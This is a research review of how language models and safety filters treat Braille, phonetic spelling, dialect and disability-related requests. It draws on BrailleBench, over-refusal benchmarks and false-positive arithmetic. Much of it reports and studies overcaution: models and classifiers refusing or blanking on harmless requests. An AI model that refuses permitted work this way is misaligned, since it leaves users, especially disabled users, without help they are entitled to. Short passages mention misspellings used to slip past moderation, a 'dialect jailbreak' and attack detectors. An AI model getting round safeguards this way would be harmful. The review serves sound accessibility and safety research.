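Zhang and colleagues took 5,570 questions from five existing English test sets. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems, AIME 2024 contains 30 competition mathematics problems, and CommonsenseQA contains multiple-choice questions about everyday life. HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA supplied 1,500 questions each that require the model to combine several facts. For example, the question about Annie Morton and Terry Richardson requires two birth dates.

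A conventional program produced all the Braille, so no language model could introduce errors into it. The program wrote mathematical notation on a single line, turning a stacked fraction into "(3) / (4)", then applied liblouis with fixed tables for Grade 1 and Grade 2. The same question therefore always gives the same Braille. The researchers checked the Braille by translating it back into print, and human experts reviewed it. Faulty Braille is therefore unlikely to explain many of the wrong answers.

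The tests covered Braille questions with English answers, English questions with Braille answers, and Braille for both. Each combination was tested in both Braille grades, with an all-English version for comparison. The main tests used Braille ASCII. The instructions were in English and specified the grade, but the model got no key to the signs and no worked examples. Replies could be up to 4,096 tokens long for AIME and 1,024 for everything else. Empty replies, refusals and replies with no recognisable answer scored zero.

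### Main results

The table gives each model's average score over the five test sets when the question was in Grade 2 Braille and the answer in English. The averages were calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Question in English | Question in Grade 2 Braille |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.5 | 39.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55.7 | 11.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51.6 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 49.6 | 6.1 |
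| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.1 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 29.6 | 0.8 |

Opus, the strongest of the six models, lost 34.9 points on average with Grade 2 but only 3.5 with Grade 1. The other five were close to useless with Grade 2, the form experienced Braille readers mostly use.

The figure of 3.5 points slightly understates Opus's average loss from Grade 1 Braille. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, Opus scored higher in Grade 1 (49.5) than in English (46.7), but Zhang and colleagues found that it reasoned step by step in 97 percent of its Grade 1 replies and 57 percent of its English replies. When they told it to reason step by step on the English questions too, its English score rose to 56.1. Measured against English scores with reasoning, the average loss from Grade 1 is 4.7 points.

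The models also had trouble writing Braille. Opus lost 22.8 points in Grade 1 and 26.8 in Grade 2 when it answered English questions in Braille, and 17.9 and 45.8 when the questions were in Braille too. Haiku scored 96.2 on GSM8K in English but 5.0 when it answered in Grade 1 and 0.1 in Grade 2. It scored over 70 for Braille answers on CommonsenseQA, but this is weak evidence that it can write Braille, because many of those answers are single words such as "bank" that look the same in Braille ASCII as in print.

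In a smaller test, with at most 100 questions from each set, the researchers also put the instructions into Braille, which is closest to the situation of someone who writes a whole message in Braille. In Grade 1, Opus scored 87 on CommonsenseQA, compared with 86 when the instructions were in English. In Grade 2, its score fell from 32 to 8 on CommonsenseQA and from 76.7 to zero on AIME. An English sentence announcing the Braille evidently helps a great deal, though it may do so by clarifying the task, by making the text less likely to trigger a filter, or both.

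### Empty answers from Opus

Opus often returned empty answers to Grade 2 questions. The next table shows its scores and the share of Grade 2 questions that got an empty answer. The last column is the Grade 2 score divided by the share of Grade 2 questions that Opus answered.

| Test set | English score | Grade 1 score | Grade 2 score | Grade 2 answers left empty | Score on answered Grade 2 questions |
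|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 97.3 | 89.8 | 67.9 | 12.1% | 77 |
| AIME 2024 | 100.0 | 90.0 | 76.7 | 20.0% | 96 |
| CommonsenseQA | 88.6 | 86.9 | 34.6 | 54.7% | 76 |
| HotpotQA | 40.0 | 38.8 | 12.0 | 64.9% | 34 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 46.7 | 49.5 | 6.9 | 71.6% | 24 |

In the last two sets alone, Opus left about 2,050 of 3,000 questions blank. On AIME, it solved 23 of the 30 problems, left six blank and got one wrong.

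These blanks account for much of Opus's average loss of 34.9 points from Grade 2. If Opus had done as well on the questions it left blank as on the ones it answered, the loss would have been about 13 points. That estimate is probably too low, since the questions it answered may have been easier to read. Still, the 34.9-point figure reflects both how well Opus reads Grade 2 and how often it answers.

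### Zero in Unicode Braille

Zhang and colleagues also gave the models the same Braille cells in different digital forms, using up to 100 questions from each set. In Unicode Braille, Opus scored zero on every set in both grades. Haiku did much worse than Opus on average in Braille ASCII, but in Grade 1 Unicode Braille it scored 19 on CommonsenseQA, 24 on HotpotQA and 29 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Qwen3 32B scored 23, 5 and 6 on the same three sets.

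Chance can't explain this gap. A model with a 19 percent chance of getting each question right would fail 100 in a row less than once in a billion attempts. Opus can also apply the rules of Braille, since it did well with the same Grade 1 cells in Braille ASCII. Something about the dot characters must have affected either Opus or whatever stood between it and the researchers. The published results for this test include only scores, so we can't tell whether the zeros were blanks, refusals or wrong answers.

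When the researchers wrote each cell as a list of dot numbers, almost every model scored zero, including Haiku. That looks like ordinary inability.

### What each explanation predicts

According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a filter stops a request before the model has produced anything, the developer should receive a reply with no text. The reply is labelled "refusal", which is confusing because the filter stopped the request, not the model. It usually also names a policy area, such as biology or cybersecurity. When the model itself refuses, the reply is ordinary text, as Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains.

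| Explanation | What the reply should contain | Label on the reply |
|---|---|---|
| A filter blocked the message | Nothing, if the block came before any output | `refusal` |
| The model refused | Sentences declining the task | Normally `end_turn` |
| The reply reached its token limit | Text that breaks off, or nothing if hidden reasoning used up the limit | `max_tokens` |
| The model couldn't decode the Braille | Usually a wrong answer, occasionally nothing | Normally `end_turn` |

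A refusal by the model is the weakest explanation for the blanks, because a refusal should contain text. It could still explain the zeros in Unicode if Opus wrote that it couldn't read the text.

Failure to decode is certainly part of the problem. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues asked the models to transcribe Braille into English. In Grade 2, Opus got 72 percent of contracted words right but only 2 percent of sentences, or 28 percent if punctuation didn't count. If each contracted word has a 72 percent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, a sentence with four such words comes out right about 27 percent of the time. But a model that misreads a question would normally give a wrong answer, and it isn't obvious why it would give none. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* says that Claude sometimes ends its turn without writing anything, though it describes this mainly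 as a problem after the model has used an external tool.

The token limit could explain the blank replies. Claude models can reason before they reply, and Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that these hidden tokens count towards the same limit. A model could therefore use all 1,024 tokens decoding contractions and return nothing, whereas a model that ran out while decoding in its visible reply would leave a partial answer. The results are consistent with this explanation. Few replies were blank on GSM8K, where the prompt calls for a step-by-step solution and the decoding can go into the visible reply. More than half were blank on CommonsenseQA, where the prompt calls for only the answer.

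This explanation depends, however, on whether hidden reasoning was turned on. Opus 4.8 leaves it off by default, and the researchers report their token limits but not this setting. They list "truncated outputs" among the problems for future work, so they evidently saw some. The token limit is a less convincing explanation for Unicode. The Annie Morton question has 45 cells in Grade 1. Even if Opus used ten tokens on each cell, it would need only 450, so it should have been able to finish at least some of the shorter questions.

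The remaining explanation is blocking by a filter, which would produce a blank like the one Opus returned. A filter that counts characters per token without exempting other scripts would also explain why Grade 1 did well, Grade 2 badly and Unicode worst. But the results would fall in the same order if the model simply had trouble reading Braille. Grade 1 keeps ordinary English spelling, which makes it both easier for the model to read and less likely to be blocked, so the pattern can't separate the two explanations.

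Other results count against a block. The questions are about ducks' eggs, revolving doors and the ages of celebrities, and most of them passed in Grade 1, so a filter would have to be reacting to the form of the text. Such a filter should stop long passages of Grade 2 at least as often as short ones, yet GSM8K produced far fewer blanks than CommonsenseQA, even though its sample problem is longer. It is also unclear which filters Opus 4.8 had. *Refusals and fallback* leaves it out of its list of models with classifiers that can decline a request, and suggests it as a substitute when those models decline. But *Handle streaming refusals* describes classifier blocks on Claude 4 and all later models.

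Haiku's better results with Unicode Braille don't rule out a filter. Anthropic sets each model's safeguards according to its capability, so a filter could block a message to Opus and let the same message through to Haiku.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the models a key to Braille's letters, punctuation and common contractions, and the results are odd under every explanation. With Grade 2 questions, Haiku's score on GSM8K rose from 9 to 47, while Opus's fell from 63 to 30 on GSM8K and from 76.7 to 6.7 on AIME. A key should help a model that can't decode Braille. It might have made the message look more like instructions for a cipher, which would fit the filter explanation, but the same kind of key did Opus little or no harm with Grade 1. It might also have led Opus into a long sign-by-sign decoding that used up the token limit. This seems likelier, since it explains why the damage was confined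 to Grade 2, where looking up single signs works badly.

Zhang and colleagues couldn't see moderation decisions, so they write that the causes of the blanks "remain hypotheses". This is a little too pessimistic for Claude models, because every successful reply has a label giving the reason it stopped. Anthropic's *Streaming refusals*, an earlier version of the documentation, describes the "refusal" label as starting with the Claude 4 models, so the researchers could probably have recorded it. Their published results don't include the labels, so BrailleBench shows that Opus 4.8 often failed to answer harmless Grade 2 questions, but not that a filter blocked any of them.

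### Photographs of Braille

A second, unrelated benchmark from October 2026 is also called BrailleBench. For *Learning to Read Braille*, Jangra, Gawane and colleagues (2026) collected 259 photographs of real Braille on paper, signs and labels, 215 in Grade 1 and 44 in Grade 2. They asked each system to transcribe the Braille and counted a transcription as correct only if it matched exactly.

| System | Grade 1 correct | Grade 2 correct |
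|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol High | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 54.0% | 11.4% |
| Claude Code with Opus 5.5 | 88.4% | 40.9% |
| A small Qwen model trained on artificial Braille images | 87.0% | 61.4% |

Claude Code, a program that lets the model crop and enlarge the picture any number of times, took about three minutes and $0.58 per photograph. The rise from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.1 suggests that models are improving quickly, so the text results for Opus 4.8 may already be out of date. Only 44 photographs are in Grade 2, so a few images can move the Grade 2 scores by ten points.

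GPT-6.1 Sol produced no transcription for 30 of the Grade 1 photographs and 22 of the Grade 2 ones. Each message contained only an English instruction and a picture, so a filter that scans text for strange symbols had no Braille characters to detect. This makes a blank reply to Braille weaker evidence of a text filter. However, Jangra and colleagues count empty replies and refusals together, and a filter for images or for the model's output could still have intervened.

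Opus 4.8, by contrast, attempted all but 6 photographs in each grade, but badly misread most of those it attempted. It answered "can" for 14 unrelated Grade 1 photographs and "Braille" for another eight. Opus usually guessed when it couldn't read a picture. This is modest evidence against the idea that it gave no response in the text tests merely because it couldn't read them, although looking at dots and interpreting contractions are different skills.

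Jangra and colleagues point out that a fluent but wrong reading can do more harm than a blank reply. A sighted teacher who doesn't know Braille can see that a blank reply has failed, but can't tell that "can" isn't what the student wrote. For the same reason, users are less likely to notice and report misreadings than blocks.

### What training can repair

Much of the difficulty with reading Braille seems to come from a shortage of suitable training data. In *BrailleLLM*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted Qwen2.5 7B, a fairly small model, to translate Braille. An ordinary tokenizer cuts a contracted word such as `L1/`, which stands for "least", into pieces unrelated to its meaning. *BrailleLLM* instead gave 6,000 common English Braille fragments a token each, and initialized each token with the model's existing representation of the matching print word. The model then had to learn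 only how context changes the meaning, not the whole code.

The test used English Braille mixed with mathematics, including the missing and extra dots that Braille writers commonly produce, and scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a correct version on a scale from 0 to 100. After 3,000 training examples, the adapted model scored 81.85, compared with 76.92 for the same model with ordinary training. After 10,000 examples, the scores were 89.64 and 88.57. For English, most of the improvement therefore came from the examples, and the special tokens helped mainly when examples were scarce. For Chinese Braille, where one sequence can stand for over a dozen characters, the special tokens raised the score after 3,000 examples from 63.19 to 82.15.

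With those tokens, `L1/` would be one token instead of two or three. Contracted Braille would then have more characters per token, and a filter that relies on that ratio might be less likely to mistake it for a cipher. Huang and colleagues built a translator and tested no filters, so this is only a calculation. A guard model about the size of the translator could plausibly learn Braille from the same kind of examples, which would let it judge what a message says.

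In *The Current State of AI for Conversion of Mathematics*, Groß, Soiffer and Soiffer (2026) reached 92 percent accuracy in converting Nemeth code, a Braille code for mathematics, to and from a standard digital format. Their best method used thousands of examples. In *I'm Sorry, but I Can't Help with Braille*, Abdullah (2026) found that leading models translated poorly between Korean and Braille, while a small model trained for the task did much better. In the abstract, Abdullah attributes the poor results to tokenization and to weak links between Korean and Braille patterns, and doesn't mention filters, although the title suggests refusals.

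The examples have to resemble the input the model will receive in use. Jangra and colleagues trained a Qwen model on artificial Braille images from an earlier project, and it correctly transcribed 96 percent of similar images but only 3.3 percent of the real Grade 1 photographs. Training the same model on their own artificial images, which varied in lighting, paper and spacing, raised the latter figure to 87 percent. Likewise, a developer who tested a filter only on tidy, computer-made Braille could wrongly conclude that it handled Braille well, even though it had never been given text with a student's typing errors.

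### Reports from Braille users

A general web search found no first-hand account of an AI system blocking someone's Braille. One search can't show that none exist, and people may not report a blank reply if they assume the model can't read Braille. Most Braille typing is also converted to print before it reaches a chatbot, which would keep the number of cases low.

The nearest first-hand report describes the opposite problem. In *Odd BSI behavior*, a post on the AppleVis forum, Brian (2025) complained that Apple's filter for vulgar language stopped working when he typed with Braille Screen Input, which lets people enter Braille on a touchscreen. He asked other users whether there was a way to make the filter cover Braille.

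## How do models and filters treat phonetic spelling, short messages and a stated disability?

Most disabled people who write unusual text write it in ordinary letters. The model or a filter may refuse a misspelled or clipped message, or the model may answer it badly. Researchers have measured the quality of answers far more often than refusals. They have also mostly studied computer-generated errors rather than text by people who have dyslexia or aphasia or who use AAC devices.

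### Misspelling and the quality of answers

The most relevant experiment on phonetic spelling tested translation. In *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025) asked six models to translate 500 passages in each of three language pairs. They put errors only in the instruction, so "Translate this from" became "Tranzlate thees from" in the phonetic version. Other versions had common misspellings, random letter changes, a beginner's phrasing or very casual wording.

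They then calculated how closely translation quality followed the instruction's similarity to the correct original. A correlation of 1 would mean that quality always fell as errors increased, and 0 would mean no relation. The correlation was 0.77 for random letter changes, 0.75 for phonetic spelling, 0.49 for common misspellings and 0.18 for simplified phrasing. These figures measure how consistently errors lowered quality, not by how much. The choice among four correctly spelled instructions affected quality more than most realistic errors did.

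When Schmidtová and colleagues read the worst results, they found that the models had usually translated the passage as well as before but had added comments or repeated the instruction, which a person can ignore. Even when random changes made the instruction unreadable to a human, the models often produced a valid translation, sometimes after treating the instruction as a cipher. In other cases they asked for clarification or returned an error message. The paper doesn't count these replies, so it gives no refusal rate.

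Errors in the question itself can do more harm. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, added typing errors to the test questions but not to the instructions, using 18 open models and 12 languages. With one typo for every ten words, the Qwen models' average score on a reading test fell from just over 50 to about 45. With seven typos for every ten words, their average score on school arithmetic fell from about 40 to about 27. Scores for judging whether one sentence follows from another hardly fell at the lowest error rate. Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy and didn't count refusals.

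Their program simulates ten-finger typing. For instance, it replaces a letter with a neighbouring key, and it swaps two letters only if different hands would type them. A person who selects letters by eye or with a single switch presumably makes other mistakes, which depend on the layout of the screen or the timing of the switch. Both teams found that models performed better on text with realistic errors than on text with random ones, and both suggest that this is because the training data contained similar errors. If so, models may perform less well on text written by AAC users, whose errors are probably rarer in training data.

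Models can do some tasks despite heavy misspelling. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) describes an LLM-based system that marks students' answers. Simulated spelling errors barely changed the average mark until about 30 percent of the characters were wrong, and large effects appeared only at 40 percent. A marker can perhaps judge an answer from its general meaning, whereas misreading one word of an arithmetic problem can lead to a wrong solution.

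### Can misspelling change a refusal?

Models sometimes refuse harmless requests because of particular words. *EVOREFUSE* (2025) describes a request for a "dangerous" cake recipe that could "explode with flavor". The model refused it, but answered after the researchers replaced the alarming words with neutral ones.

*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tested the cause more directly. The researchers trained several versions of a model on the same 256 harmful requests. For each version, they added a stock refusal sentence only to the roughly 51 responses containing one chosen word, such as "kill" or "steal". Each version then answered harmless questions containing its chosen word less often.

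If familiar words trigger refusals, a misspelling could make a refusal less likely. For example, a model might answer a programmer who asks how to "kil" a frozen process but refuse if the word were spelled correctly. This is plausible, but neither paper reports a test of it.

Filters that search for banned words have a related problem, because people deliberately misspell those words. Sperduti and Moreo's survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes how people use misspellings to get past moderation tools and spam filters. A developer could respond by matching every word within one letter of a banned word.

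A filter that looks for near matches to banned words might misjudge dyslexic writing. Suppose it flags any word that differs from "shoot" by one letter. "Shoes" differs by two and passes, but someone who spells by sound may write "shoos", which differs by one, and the filter would flag a question about footwear. Applied to "poison", the same rule would flag "prison" but miss "poyzun", which differs by three letters. How often such errors happened would depend on the word list and on whether the filter also considered the rest of the sentence.

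Another option is to correct the spelling before the text reaches the filter. Sperduti and Moreo say that many industrial systems do this, but they don't regard it as a full solution, partly because people disagree about what counts as standard spelling. Correcting "shoos" to "shoes" would help the writer, but a corrector could also choose "shoot" and create a false positive itself.

### Short messages and character counts

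The table applies Zychlinski and Kainan's characters-per-token filter, with its thresholds of 2.69 to 2.92, to an invented request. For this example, each correctly spelled word or single letter counts as one token and each misspelled word as two, though real tokenizers will give different counts.

| Message | Characters | Tokens, by assumption | Characters per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| I need help to write a letter to my landlord because the heat is broken | 71 | 15 | 4.73 |
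| need help write letter landlord heat broken | 43 | 7 | 6.14 |
| need help rite leter landlord heet brokin | 41 | 11 | 3.73 |
| n h w l l h b | 13 | 7 | 1.86 |

At 5 words a minute, the full sentence takes three minutes to write and the clipped version less than a minute and a half. The clipped version is also less likely to trigger this filter, because it leaves out mostly short words, which pull the average down.

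Misspelling moves the average the other way, but not enough to matter here. If the tokenizer split every misspelled word into three pieces, the ratio would be 2.73, which is below the thresholds for Gemma 3 and GPT-4o but above those for Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2. Only the row of initials clearly fails, and AAC software normally expands initials before sending. A classifier trained to detect gibberish could still flag the misspelled version, and this kind of calculation can't show whether it would.

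### Dialect and stated identity

Tests with disabled users are missing, but research on other groups can partly stand in for them. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared users who sound like members of a group with users who say they belong to it. They took 2,219 unfinished sentences about gender, race, religion and politics from a dataset based on Wikipedia, and asked two open models to respond to each in one sentence.

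Only the wording around the unfinished sentence changed. In some versions, the user stated an identity, as in "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". In others, the instruction had features of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) or of Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore. The AAVE version included "wif" for "with", which someone who spells by sound might also write. A control version used plain English and gave no identity.

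Qwen 3 never refused, so the results in the table come from Gemma 3 alone. Each version contained 2,201 requests.

| Version | Requests not fulfilled | Share | Outright refusals among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 100 | 4.5% | 5 |
| AAVE | 119 | 5.4% | 3 |
| Singlish | 18 | 0.8% | 2 |
| User says he is Singaporean | 414 | 18.8% | 6 |
| User says he is White | 455 | 20.7% | 15 |
| User says he is Black | 637 | 28.9% | 7 |

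Haq and Saldías describe a "dialect jailbreak" that brings refusals close to zero, but compared with plain English, only Singlish had this effect. AAVE did slightly worse than plain English, although the gap of 19 requests in 2,201 could easily be chance. The results therefore count against the view that models always refuse unusual language more often, but they don't show that unusual language generally helps.

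Requests went unfulfilled more often when the user stated an identity. Even the user who said he was White had more than four times as many unfulfilled requests as the user who said nothing about himself. Every statement also gave a gender and a job, and no version mentioned the job alone, so much of the increase may come from adding any irrelevant introduction. The gap between the Black and White versions is better evidence that race itself mattered, because those prompts differed by one word.

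Nearly 98 percent of the failures were evasions, such as asking the user to "provide the full prompt", which is an understandable reply to an unfinished sentence. Gemma refused outright only 38 times in 13,206 requests. Haq and Saldías count both evasions and outright refusals as refusals because neither gives users what they asked for. Their headline figures are therefore weak evidence about safety training, but both kinds of response still make extra work for users, especially AAC users who type slowly.

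The dialect was artificial. The researchers drafted the instructions with help from a language model, checked them against linguistic guidelines and left the rest of each request in standard English. A message misspelled throughout could get a different response.

In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) studied how refusals vary with the group a request targets. They inserted the names of 41 groups into 800 templates for hateful or demeaning text and sent the resulting requests to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. The models generally refused more often when the target was Mexican or transgender people than when it was French people or men, so changing the name of the group can be enough to change whether a model refuses. Refusing these requests protected the targeted group, so the rates don't show how the models treat harmless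 requests. The groups covered gender, sexual orientation, religion and nationality, but not disability.

### Prompts that mention a disability

The largest set of questions about disability itself is in *AccessEval*, by Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025). They used GPT-4o to write 234 ordinary questions and adapt each one to nine types of disability, which produced 2,106 adapted versions, then checked the questions by hand. For example, "How can parents support children's education at home?" became a question about children with vision impairments. They gave the questions to 21 models and scored the answers for tone, stereotyping and quality, using another language model to judge quality.

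Mentioning a disability lowered the quality score by at least 5 percent in 29 percent of comparisons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 49 percent for GPT-4o. Speech impairments had the largest share of drops, 48 percent across the models. Some answers were wrong, such as one that recommended captions for people with visual impairments.

These percentages count the answers that got worse without subtracting those that improved, so random variation alone would produce many falls in score. Panda and colleagues' tests on average scores suggest that chance doesn't explain the whole difference. But a question about a particular disability may be harder to answer well, so some of the gap could reflect difficulty rather than bias.

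*AccessEval* reports no refusal rate. The judge's lowest score, 1 out of 10, means a model declined to respond, so the researchers could probably calculate the rate from their data. The questions are in standard English and are often about disabled people, with nothing to show that a disabled person is asking.

*Who's Asking?* (Hari, Panda and colleagues, 2025) reused the questions to test whether eight open models would guess the writer's gender, income, education, location and cultural background. Seven of the models guessed about as often when a question mentioned a disability as when it didn't. The small models, for example, guessed in 49.1 percent of disability cases and 48.9 percent of neutral ones. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which guessed about 12 percentage points more often when a disability was mentioned. Declining would have been better, since the questions gave no real basis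 for a guess, but the results provide no evidence that mentioning a disability makes models less likely to respond.

In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured refusals by 16 open models that were asked how various kinds of people would label a text. One question was whether "a physically-disabled person" would call it offensive. In a statistical model that held the language model, the task and the wording constant, the odds of a refusal were about 2.2 times as high for "physically-disabled" as for "able-bodied" (coefficients of 0.68 and −0.12, and e^0.80 ≈ 2.2). The coefficients for "Black" and "White" were much larger, at 2.62 and 2.18.

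Refusal rates depended more on the model than on any description of the person it was asked to speak for. When asked to rate offensive text, Llama 2 13B refused 87.4 percent of the time and the newer Llama 3.2 3B only 0.1 percent. Newer Qwen models also refused less, but Gemma 2 refused more than Gemma. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues asked the models to speak for a disabled person, which a model might reasonably decline to do. Their result doesn't measure how often a model refuses to help someone who says they are disabled.

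Haq and Saldías found that a self-introduction made one model less likely to do what the user asked, which is a reason to test Anthropic's advice to surround encoded text with an explanation before relying on it. It isn't a reason to drop the advice, because a user's race and job had nothing to do with the sentence Gemma had to complete, whereas "I have spelled this by sound" tells the model how to read the message. In BrailleBench, Opus did far better with Grade 2 Braille when an English instruction introduced it.

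Writers can also explain their text without mentioning a disability. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) points out that disabled people often have to disclose a disability repeatedly to get access, so this option has some value to them. A direct test would compare the same misspelled request sent with no explanation, with an explanation of the spelling, and with a statement that the writer has dyslexia. None of these studies made that comparison.

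### What AAC users need from a system

For people who speak through a device, a refusal can affect their conversations with other people as well as with a computer. Frisch and colleagues describe AAC users' wish to control what they say and how they present themselves to others. They argue that a system must let people enter anything they want, including proper names, acronyms and passwords, which software predicts badly. They suggest testing this by asking people to copy phrases with rare words, or to write something they expect the system to handle badly.

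A filter that judges form could undermine this requirement by mistaking a password or an unusual acronym for encoded text. If a language model inside the device suggests whole sentences, its safety training could also limit what the user can easily say. Frisch and colleagues mention talking to a doctor as a case where exact wording matters. A patient may need to describe an overdose, an assault or a sexual symptom, and a model that avoids those subjects might offer no useful suggestions. The user would then have to spell out the most sensitive part of the conversation letter by letter. These risks follow from how such devices work, but Frisch and colleagues discuss text prediction and report no tests of safety filters.

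Delay is also a problem for AAC users, who often lose their turn because the conversation has moved on before they finish a message. A request to rephrase would make that more likely. Their writing style can also change within a day. Someone with ALS may compose their own sentences in the morning and rely on predicted text when tired, so a filter that treated a change of style as suspicious could wrongly flag them.

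Frisch and colleagues haven't tested their proposals for AI features with AAC users, and they say that any such work should involve those users from the start. They recommend counting how often people correct the system's suggestions and asking them how well the final text matched what they meant. Typing speed alone wouldn't show whether the system had changed a user's meaning, because a device that quickly replaced an angry sentence with a polite one would still score well on words per minute.

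## What do published false-positive rates say about small groups of users?

A filter's false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages it flags. Developers usually publish one rate for all their users or for a standard set of test questions. Either rate can be very low even if the filter blocks everything a small group writes.

### How researchers measure over-refusal

Over-refusal means refusing or blocking a harmless request. To measure it, researchers send a model harmless requests that sound alarming and count how many go unanswered. Two widely used collections of such requests are XSTest (2023), which includes the question "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?", and OR-Bench (2024). *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a common way of scoring the replies. Another language model labels each one as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and the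 over-refusal rate is the share with either refusal label.

Early scores on these tests are now mostly of historical interest. In August 2026, Jordan ran XSTest's 250 harmless questions and the 1,319 questions in OR-Bench's hard subset on six commercial models (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, 2026). A reply counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies agreed.

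| Model | Refused on XSTest | Refused on OR-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% |

On XSTest, each model refused between one and seven questions, so the test can hardly separate them any more. OR-Bench-Hard still can.

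The table covers only refusals that the models wrote. Anthropic's filter blocked another 17.4 percent of the OR-Bench-Hard questions sent to Opus 5, so it caused almost three quarters of Opus 5's over-refusal. Jordan could separate blocks from refusals by reading the labels that companies attach to replies, but the published BrailleBench results leave out those labels. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of biology questions, counts empty and filtered replies as refusals. Under that rule, a blank reply to a Braille question would count as a refusal even if the model had only run out of tokens.

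Measured refusal rates also depend on the scoring method. Some researchers use software that searches for stock refusal phrases at the start of a reply. Across all of Jordan's test prompts, GPT-5 mini's refusal rate was 32.8 percent by this method and 20.9 percent according to the judges. The software's figure was higher because the model often began with a refusal phrase and then answered.

XSTest and OR-Bench test how filters handle words such as "criminal" in ordinary English questions. A filter that blocked every Braille character could get a perfect score on XSTest, because none of its questions contains one. Low false-positive rates on these tests therefore don't show how a filter treats unusual spelling or another script.

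Even a change of vocabulary can make an earlier false-positive rate unreliable. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set eight attack detectors to flag about 5 percent of ordinary prompts, then gave them harmless prompts from OR-Bench. The detectors flagged between 2 and 55 percent of these. One detector's rate rose from 4 to 55 percent, while another's fell from 4 to 3 percent. The team's own detector, which had similar prompts among its reference examples, had the lowest rate.

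### How an average can hide a total exclusion

The overall rate is an average in which each group counts according to how many messages it sends. If a group sends a share *s* of all messages, the filter flags a share *g* of the group's messages, and it flags a share *r* of everyone else's, then:

overall rate = *s* × *g* + (1 − *s*) × *r*

Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's filter flagged 0.05 percent of queries, or 1 in 2,000, in a trial on real traffic. If one group sent 1 in every 2,000 queries, and the filter blocked all of that group's queries and nobody else's, the overall rate would be the same. They give no breakdown by group, so their figure doesn't rule this out, although nothing suggests that it happened.

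More realistically, the filter would also flag some messages from other people. In the next table, it blocks everything the group sends and 0.05 percent of everything else. The shares are illustrative, since nobody has published the share of chatbot messages that contain Braille.

| Group's share of all messages | Added to the overall rate | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.05 percentage points | 0.100% |
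| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 percentage points | 0.060% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 percentage points | 0.051% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001 percentage points | 0.0501% |

If Braille made up 1 message in 100,000, blocking all of it would add only about 0.001 percentage points to a filter's false-positive rate. A company whose filter wrongly blocked 0.05 percent of other messages, and which rounded to two decimal places, would publish a rate of 0.05 percent whether the filter blocked all Braille or none of it.

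The same arithmetic applies when developers set a filter's threshold. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated most of their classifiers to flag 0.1 percent of a public collection of conversations. If 1 conversation in 100,000 were in Braille, blocking every one would account for only a hundredth of the flagged conversations. Blocking Braille would not affect the rate at all if the collection contained none. Developers can therefore learn almost nothing from this kind of calibration about whether a filter wrongly blocks a small group.

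An overall rate is more informative about large groups. A group's rate can't be higher than the overall rate divided by the group's share of messages. If a group sends 10 percent of messages and the overall rate is 0.05 percent, the filter wrongly flags at most 0.5 percent of the group's messages. The lowest estimates of dyslexia in the United States are about 10 percent of the population. If people with dyslexia use a chatbot as much as everyone else, an overall rate that low rules out widespread blocking of their messages. The filter could still block many messages from the few whose spelling is furthest from the standard, because they are a small group.

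Rates per message also don't show how many people are affected. Suppose a million people each send the same number of messages. A rate of 0.05 percent could mean that everyone loses 1 message in 2,000, or that 500 people can't use the chatbot at all. Those 500 would probably give up after a few attempts, and the published rate would then fall because they were sending fewer messages, even though the filter hadn't changed. No company has published data that would show whether this happens.

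### A measured gap between groups

False-positive rates can differ widely between English dialects. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) studied filters for programs that generate images from text. They adapted 2,400 harmless captions into image requests and had a language model rewrite them in five dialects. One filter, NSFW-T, flagged 15.58 percent of the requests in Standard American English, 32.37 percent in African American Vernacular English and 43.75 percent in Chicano English. It flagged Indian English requests about as often as the standard ones and Jamaican English requests less often.

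If Chicano English made up 1 percent of requests and the rest were in Standard American English, NSFW-T's overall rate would be 15.9 percent, compared with 15.6 percent if all requests were in Standard American English. The average would barely change even though the filter flagged Chicano English almost three times as often. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) therefore recommends that companies buying a filter ask for error rates by language and dialect, "not averages".

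Kim and colleagues also checked whether NSFW-T was reacting to odd text in general. They added random typos to the standard requests until these differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did, on a numerical measure of similarity. Typos didn't have the same effect as dialect, and the difference reached 28.29 percentage points. This is mildly reassuring for people who make random typing errors, but less so for people who spell by sound, because phonetic spellings can match dialect ones. In the dialect version of a harmless request for a photograph of an unmade bed, "and" became "an'", "of" became "o'", and some of the wording changed. The filter's score rose from 0.07 to 0.69, where anything above 0.5 counts as toxic.

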